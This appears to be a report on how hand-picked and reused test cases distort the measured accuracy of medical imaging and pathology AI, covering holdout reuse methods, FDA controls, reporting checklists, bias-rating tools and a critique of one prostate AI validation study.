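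The inflation can be much larger when developers react to each result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with artificial data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels assigned at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the cases for training and held out the other half. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed related to the label, kept those with a similar relationship in the held-out set, and combined 500 of them in a simple vote. This classifier scored more than 63% on the held-out set.

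The analyst had used the held-out set only to check attributes one at a time. By chance, each attribute that passed predicted the label in that set slightly better than a coin toss, about 50.6% of the time. The vote combined 500 of these small advantages, none of which would exist in new cases.

*Machine learning for medical imaging* describes a similar problem, "overfitting by observer", in which researchers keep adjusting a method until its measured score improves. It cites an experiment in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance results on random data, even with cross-validation.

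Developers can learn even more from a test set if they look at individual errors. Suppose a pathologist reviews the slides that the AI missed and notices that many have folded tissue. The developer collects new slides with folds, retrains the AI and tests it again on the original set. The test set has now guided the training, even though none of its slides entered the training data. The new version may be better at folded tissue, but its score will probably overstate its overall improvement, because the developer worked on the weaknesses that happened to show up in that set.

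Ideally, researchers would test each new version on new cases drawn at random from the intended population, as Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) point out in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*. But cases with a reliable diagnosis are scarce and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse a test set safely.

### Revealing less about each result

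Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, in which the analyst can use the held-out set only through a program. For each version the analyst submits, the program compares the scores on the training set and the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops returning scores.

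On the random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, although its answers could be off by up to four percentage points. In another experiment, where 20 of the attributes really were related to the label, the analyst could still build a good classifier. *Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning* (Borfitz, 2019) reports on a talk by Alexej Gossmann of the FDA, who had tried the method on AI that keeps learning after release. He said the gap between the reported and the true AUC was much narrower with Thresholdout than with unrestricted testing.

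The mathematical guarantee is hard to achieve with medical data. For 20 versions, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, Dwork and colleagues' formula requires about 4.5 million test cases, even with the smallest possible budget. They note that the settings in the proof are not intended for direct use, and the method worked in their own experiments with 10,000 held-out cases. Many pathology test sets have only a few hundred slides. The guarantee also assumes a random sample from the population of interest, so Thresholdout would not correct the bias introduced by hand-picking slides.

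*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed for smaller test sets. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA. A developer who submits a modified AI learns only whether it passed, not its score.

Even a series of yes-or-no answers reveals something about the test set. The developer's next version may depend on the last answer, so there is one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on. Over ten tests, that adds up to 1,023 possible versions. The simplest way to keep the overall chance of a wrong approval at 5% is to divide the 5% equally among these versions, so that each is tested at an error rate of 0.005%. Such a test needs about 3.6 times as many cases as a single ordinary test to have the same 80% chance of approving a real improvement.

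Feng and colleagues reduce this drawback in two ways. When a version passes, they transfer its share of the 5% to later tests. They also account for the dependence between the results of successive versions, which are usually very similar. In their experiments, these methods controlled wrong approvals and approved substantially more real improvements than earlier methods did.

### The FDA's controls on reuse

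The FDA's 2022 radiology guidance discourages reusing test cases and recommends new ones whenever a developer has retrained the AI. It recommends several controls for developers who want to reuse cases anyway.

| Control | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the test cases at random from a larger pool that grows over time | Repeated testing on the same cases | Any bias in the way developers fill the pool |
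| Set a small, fixed limit on how often each case is used | Gradual tuning to familiar cases | The guidance doesn't give a number |
| Put up a "firewall", so that only summary results leave the assessment team | Developers studying individual errors | Summary results still show which version did better |
| Log who used the data, under what conditions and with what result | Unreported test runs | The log records misuse but can't prevent it |
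| Retire cases from outdated equipment | Results that no longer match current practice | Rare cases are lost along with the rest |
| Recruit new readers for each reader study | Clinicians remembering earlier cases or results | The AI may still be tuned to the cases |

Random draws help most when the pool is large. If it has 5,000 cases and each test uses 500, two tests will share about 50 cases on average. But the draws can only be as representative as the pool. If a company adds mainly the errors that its customers report, the pool will become harder each year, and an unchanged AI will seem to get worse. New cases therefore need to enter the pool by consecutive or random sampling too.

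The firewall has to apply to clinical advisers as well as programmers. A pathologist who reviews the test errors and then suggests pitfalls for the next training set passes on the information that the firewall is supposed to block.

The FDA also asks developers who reuse cases to report results separately for reused and new cases. Suppose a new version finds 96% of 200 cancers from earlier tests but 91% of 200 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the developer has probably tuned the AI to the old cases. A two-point gap would be weak evidence of this with so few cancers. The developer must also have chosen both groups in the same way, since harder new cases would produce the same pattern.

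Other experts are stricter. *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* and Homeyer and colleagues both recommend using a test set only once, as in competitions where the organisers keep it private.

### Can the official recommendations be reconciled?

The binding US rule for pathology software, eCFR's *§ 864.3750 Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* (June 2026 version), seems to contradict the EMPAIA recommendations by Homeyer and colleagues. The rule requires samples that represent the "entire spectrum of challenging cases" the software is likely to encounter, whereas Homeyer and colleagues recommend using all routine images, without selection.

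The contradiction mostly disappears because the tests have different purposes. The phrase about challenging cases applies to technical studies, which check whether the software marks the right part of a slide and gives consistent results across scanners and laboratories. These studies can test a rare pitfall only if the sample includes it, but its share of the sample matters less. An estimate of how often the software will be right in practice depends heavily on that share, so its sample needs the mix of cases seen in routine practice.

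For studies that compare pathologists with and without the software, the US rule instead requires enough cases from each relevant group, including challenging diagnoses, to give a result and a confidence interval for that group. Homeyer and colleagues likewise want separate results for subsets. The FDA's radiology guidance is compatible with this approach, since it accepts consecutive cases and encourages stress tests, while acknowledging that stress tests introduce bias.

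A routine set and a separate difficult set would therefore mostly satisfy all three documents. The problem arises when a developer mixes the two and publishes one figure for the combined set, as with the enriched test set for Paige Prostate.

The US rule also doesn't specify who may choose the challenging cases, or whether that person may look at the AI's results first. A developer could fill every required category with difficult slides that the AI already gets right. The FDA's advice against selecting cases by the AI's performance would prevent this, but that advice is not binding and appears only in the radiology guidance. Blinded selection by an outsider would be a sensible addition to the pathology rule.

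Routine sampling is harder to use in reader studies, because each pathologist might have to read thousands of slides to see enough difficult cancers. Enrichment avoids this problem, but it also changes how pathologists read, and separate scoring can't undo that change.

European law is less specific. Homeyer and colleagues found no detailed requirements for test sets in the EU regulation on diagnostic devices. They also discussed a proposed AI law that would have required test data to be representative, complete and free of errors. The EU softened this wording in the AI Act it adopted in 2024, which requires the data to be "sufficiently representative", and complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". A test set consisting only of pitfalls would be hard to defend under that standard as evidence of everyday accuracy, but the Act doesn't prescribe a sampling method that would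 rule it out.

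## What should papers report about case selection, and do they?

Good sampling helps readers only if the paper describes it. The Budapest researchers, for example, didn't report how many simple cases they had removed.

### What a reader needs to know

To judge an accuracy figure, a reader needs to know who chose the cases, when and by what criteria, and whether the people who chose them had seen the AI's output. The reader also needs to know how many cases were eligible, how many were excluded and why, the case mix, and the separate results for ordinary and difficult cases.

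A paper could report how its difficult cases were selected, and give the AI's result on them next to its result on routine cases, in three or four sentences. Suppose a pathologist who has never seen the AI's output lists all 212 archived cancers shorter than 1 mm before the developer trains the final version. The developer excludes 12 with unreadable scans, a computer draws 100 of the remaining 200, and the AI finds 82 of those 100.

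Several groups have published checklists of what authors should report. The most relevant is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The table compares its items with what readers need to know.

| What the reader needs | What STARD-AI requires |
|---|---|
| Who chose the cases | Nothing on this, only who labelled them |
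| When they chose them | Where and when the researchers identified eligible participants, and whether they planned data collection before running the AI |
| Criteria | Inclusion and exclusion criteria in the order applied, and whether the series was consecutive, random or convenience |
| Whether the choosers knew the AI's output | Nothing on this, only whether the people who set the reference standard knew it |
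| Numbers eligible and excluded | A diagram of the flow of participants |
| Case mix | Severity among diseased cases, other diagnoses among disease-free cases, and whether the data match the intended-use population |
| Results by difficulty | Any analyses of how accuracy varies, and any error analysis |

The list therefore leaves out two facts that matter a great deal when experts hand-pick cases. Authors can also comply with the sampling item by writing "convenience series", a term that could cover both the easiest slides to get and slides someone picked because the AI had failed on them. Results by difficulty are optional, since authors have to describe such analyses only if they did any.

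A completed checklist shows where a paper reports information, but not whether that information is adequate. One copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a study of AI that analyses sound, gives a location in the paper for every item on participant selection. The items on sample size, error analysis, registration and the study protocol are blank.

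CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, covers imaging studies and includes sections on the reference data, the split between training and test sets, and the training itself. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends TRIPOD+AI for reporting how researchers developed a model and tested it internally, and adding STARD when they evaluate a diagnostic test.

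### How reviewers score the selection

Authors use reporting checklists, while people who review a body of research use risk-of-bias tools to decide how far to trust each study. The usual tool for diagnostic tests is *QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011). Reviewers rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear in four areas: patient selection, the test under study, the reference standard, and flow and timing. For the first three, they also rate whether the study applies to their own question.

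Three questions guide the rating for patient selection: whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample, whether they avoided recruiting sick and healthy people separately, and whether they avoided inappropriate exclusions. A hand-picked test set fails the first question, regardless of who picked it or what they knew about the AI.

The rating does not show the direction of the bias. A set of textbook cancers and a set of pitfalls can both be rated "high risk", although the first probably makes the AI look better and the second worse. "Unclear" usually means the authors didn't explain their selection, so a study with that rating may have used a good sample.

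Newer tools add questions about AI, but not necessarily about hand-picked cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology*, a review of AI that predicts a genetic feature of bowel cancer from slides, applied three tools to every study. It used QUADAS-2 for patient selection, the AI extension of QUADAS-2 for matters such as data quality, labelling, thresholds and external validation, and PROBAST-AI, a tool for prediction models, mainly to look for overfitting and small samples.

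*Quadas-3* (2026), the successor to QUADAS-2, could make a bigger difference. Reviewers judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. According to the University of Bristol, they also have to define an ideal accuracy trial for their question before they assess any studies. If a developer reports one result for consecutive slides and another for a difficult set, reviewers can rate the first as low risk of bias and the second as high risk. Under QUADAS-2, the difficult set could have led reviewers to rate the whole study as high risk.

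### What the audits found

*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (McGenity, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit in pathology, reviewed 100 studies. The 48 studies whose results could be combined had an average sensitivity of 96.3% and specificity of 93.3%. Patient selection had a high or unclear risk of bias in 42 of them (88%).

Not all of that 88% is evidence of hand-picking. The reviewers list their most common concerns about patient selection and the AI test together. These include samples that were neither random nor consecutive and unexplained selection methods, but also a lack of external validation and uncertainty about whether training and test data had mixed. The review covers only studies published by June 2022, three years before STARD-AI came out, so it can't show whether that checklist has helped.

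McGenity and colleagues warn that accuracy might be lower if researchers repeated the work without these problems. That is likely where the test cases were unusually clear, but not where they included many pitfalls. Only six of the 48 studies had a low risk of bias in patient selection, too few for a useful comparison with the rest. Such comparisons can also mislead. Studies with an external test set reported higher accuracy than those without one, even though data from new hospitals usually make the task harder.

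Ratings also depend on the reviewers. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* cites an earlier review of pathology AI in which 64% of studies had a low risk of bias in patient selection, compared with one in eight in the 2024 review. The two reviews covered different studies, but a gap that large suggests they also applied different standards. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Opportunities in Liver Pathology*, the reviewers rated patient selection as high risk if a study had fewer than 60 slides, all from one centre. A large set of hand-picked slides from several hospitals would pass under that rule.

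Reviews from 2026 still find problems with case selection. In *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*, which covers 46 studies of AI for an early form of breast cancer, most studies had a high risk of bias in patient selection because of "retrospective or non-representative sampling". *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Diagnostic Pathology*, which covers 13 studies, also attributes problems to retrospective designs. But a retrospective study can use a consecutive series from an archive, in which nobody has picked the cases. Treating all archived cases as suspect makes it harder to identify the studies that used hand-picked ones.

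Zhao and colleagues judged the 34 reader studies in their Oxford review more favourably. They had concerns about bias in 17, mostly because radiologists might have remembered cases from an earlier reading. They generally rated patient selection as low risk, even though about half the cases in an average study were cancers. Their tool, QUADAS-C, is for comparisons between tests, and most of the studies showed radiologists the same cases with and without AI. That makes the comparison fairer, but the size of AI's benefit still depends on the cases.

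In one of the 34 studies, Sui and colleagues tested radiologists on scans of 52 oesophageal cancers that all the radiologists at the hospital had originally missed, plus 48 normal scans. The radiologists tested did far worse without AI than predicted from the other studies, but were within the predicted range with it. Selecting cases because people got them wrong can produce this pattern by itself, as with the disputed slides described earlier.

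The Oxford reviewers also checked the studies against CLAIM. On average, the studies met 66% of the criteria on dividing the data, 55% of those on the reference data and 31% of those on training. These scores may be a little harsh, because the criteria suit studies of AI alone better than reader studies. It is harder to excuse that only one study in the pooled analysis clearly stated the threshold behind its sensitivity and specificity.

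### What an overall figure can hide

For commercial radiology products, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) looked at whether studies report results by sex, age and race in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*. They did not examine case difficulty, but their formula for the worst result that an overall figure can hide works for any subgroup:

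lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ (subgroup's share of the diseased cases)

It assumes that every missed case belongs to the subgroup. The studies they collected had an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. Sensitivity for women could therefore have been as low as 66%. (They used each group's share of all patients, which gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in every group.)

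The invented AI from the earlier examples has an overall sensitivity of 96.2% in routine work, where 10% of cancers are difficult. A reader who knew only those two numbers could work out that its sensitivity on difficult cancers was at least 62%. The true figure is 80%. If the paper didn't give the share of difficult cancers, the reader couldn't work out a lower limit.

Reporting results separately by difficulty requires many cases. Walston and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a sensitivity of 85% from one of 95% takes about 140 diseased patients in each group. If 20% of slides show cancer and 10% of the cancers are difficult, a laboratory would have to collect about 7,000 consecutive slides to get 140 difficult cancers. The number of slides required may be one reason papers rarely report results by difficulty, and it is a good argument for a separate set of difficult cases.

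### Reading the 150 prostate slides

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, the prostate study used at the start of this report to explain sensitivity and specificity, came out in July 2026, ten months after STARD-AI. Its AI found all 109 cancers and correctly identified 38 of 41 benign slides. How difficult were those slides?

The researchers describe their sources in some detail. Hospitals in India supplied sequential biopsy cases from January 2021 to January 2022 through a biobank. A slide was eligible if a pathologist could make a diagnosis from it, which allowed small folds or uneven staining but ruled out extensive folding, crushing or blur. The two experts who set the reference standard didn't know the AI's answers.

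The researchers don't report how many slides from those cases were eligible, how many they excluded, who chose the final 150, or whether that person had seen the AI's output. Staff of Qritive, the company behind the AI, took part in the quality checks.

"Sequential" also describes only the cases, not the slides. A case usually has 12 to 18 tissue samples, but the researchers included at most two slides from each. The test would have been easy if they picked the slides with the most tumour, and hard if they picked those with the least, as Paige did for its challenging cases. Cancer appeared on 73% of the slides, whereas only about 26% of biopsies from consecutive patients at Yale had cancer or suspicious glands. Indian hospitals may see more advanced disease, but the researchers probably favoured slides with cancer when choosing from each case. Cancer also appeared on 73% of the slides used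 to develop the AI, so the test slides were probably not chosen differently.

The cancers were mostly of higher grades.

| Grade group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer slides | 4 | 24 | 24 | 19 | 38 |

The researchers call the set "enriched for higher-grade disease", which sounds like a deliberate choice. Elsewhere they suggest that the mix may reflect the region, where few men have screening and many see a doctor late. If so, the set could be representative of those hospitals but not of a country with widespread screening. A count of eligible slides by grade would have shown whether the researchers deliberately selected more higher-grade cases.

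The mix of grades matters most for the AI's grading. It assigned the correct grade group to 57 of the 109 cancers (52%). The published errors imply that it was right on at most 5 of the 28 cancers in groups 1 and 2, and on at least 52 of the 81 in groups 3 to 5. At those rates, it would be right about 30% of the time in a laboratory where 70% of cancers were in groups 1 and 2.

The effect on cancer detection is harder to estimate. Eleven pathologists read the same slides without AI, and their majority verdict missed only two cancers, both small and low-grade, so most of the cancers can't have been very difficult for people. But a majority vote hides individual mistakes. If each pathologist independently had a 70% chance of spotting a given cancer, the majority would still find it 92% of the time. Each pathologist's results would have measured difficulty better, as would the size of each tumour,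 which the researchers don't report.

The reported 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity is 100% to 100%, which can't be right for a sample of 109. An exact calculation gives about 97% to 100%. For the four cancers in grade group 1, the interval runs from 40% to 100%, so the perfect score is very weak evidence that the AI reliably detects low-grade disease.

Specificity depends on the 41 benign slides, and the researchers don't report how many contained inflammation, shrunken glands or other look-alikes. All three false alarms were on folded tissue or a staining fault. The rule about which folds and stains were too bad to include therefore directly affected specificity, but nobody can tell by how much without the number of excluded slides.

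The training labels suggest another weakness. To avoid missing cancers, the developers labelled two kinds of suspicious but non-cancerous change as cancer, so the AI would be likely to flag a benign slide that contained either. Only three test slides had such changes, and all three also showed extensive cancer, so the AI's specificity on benign slides with these changes is unknown. If such slides made up 5% of a laboratory's benign slides and the AI flagged every one, its specificity would fall from 92.7% to about 88%.

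The two experts also agreed on a diagnosis for every slide without additional stains. In the Oxford prostate study, pathologists requested such stains in about 40% of cases. Stains were less available in India, so the experts may have been more willing to decide without them, but the set may also have contained few doubtful slides. On balance, the set was probably easier than routine work at a hospital that sees many small, low-grade cancers.

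### Why disclosure is not a correction

If the researchers had reported that someone chose the slide with the most tumour from each case, readers would know that sensitivity in routine work was probably below the reported 100%. They wouldn't know how far below, because the test set would have contained too few small tumours. They also couldn't recompute the result for a laboratory with more low-grade cancers, because the set has only four.

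If a test set contains only cases the AI got wrong, the AI scores zero on it, so disclosing how the cases were selected doesn't make that score a useful measure of accuracy.

In these situations, a hospital needs a new test on different cases. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) recommend this for software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. They warn that developers' own test sets may contain too much obvious disease, and point to an independent platform run by the health organisation FIND, which tests competing products on the same X-rays. They don't consider that platform sufficient by itself. The World Health Organization advises screening programmes to also run a short study on their own routine patients, to check that the chosen threshold finds enough of the tuberculosis cases and to count how many people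 it would send for further tests.
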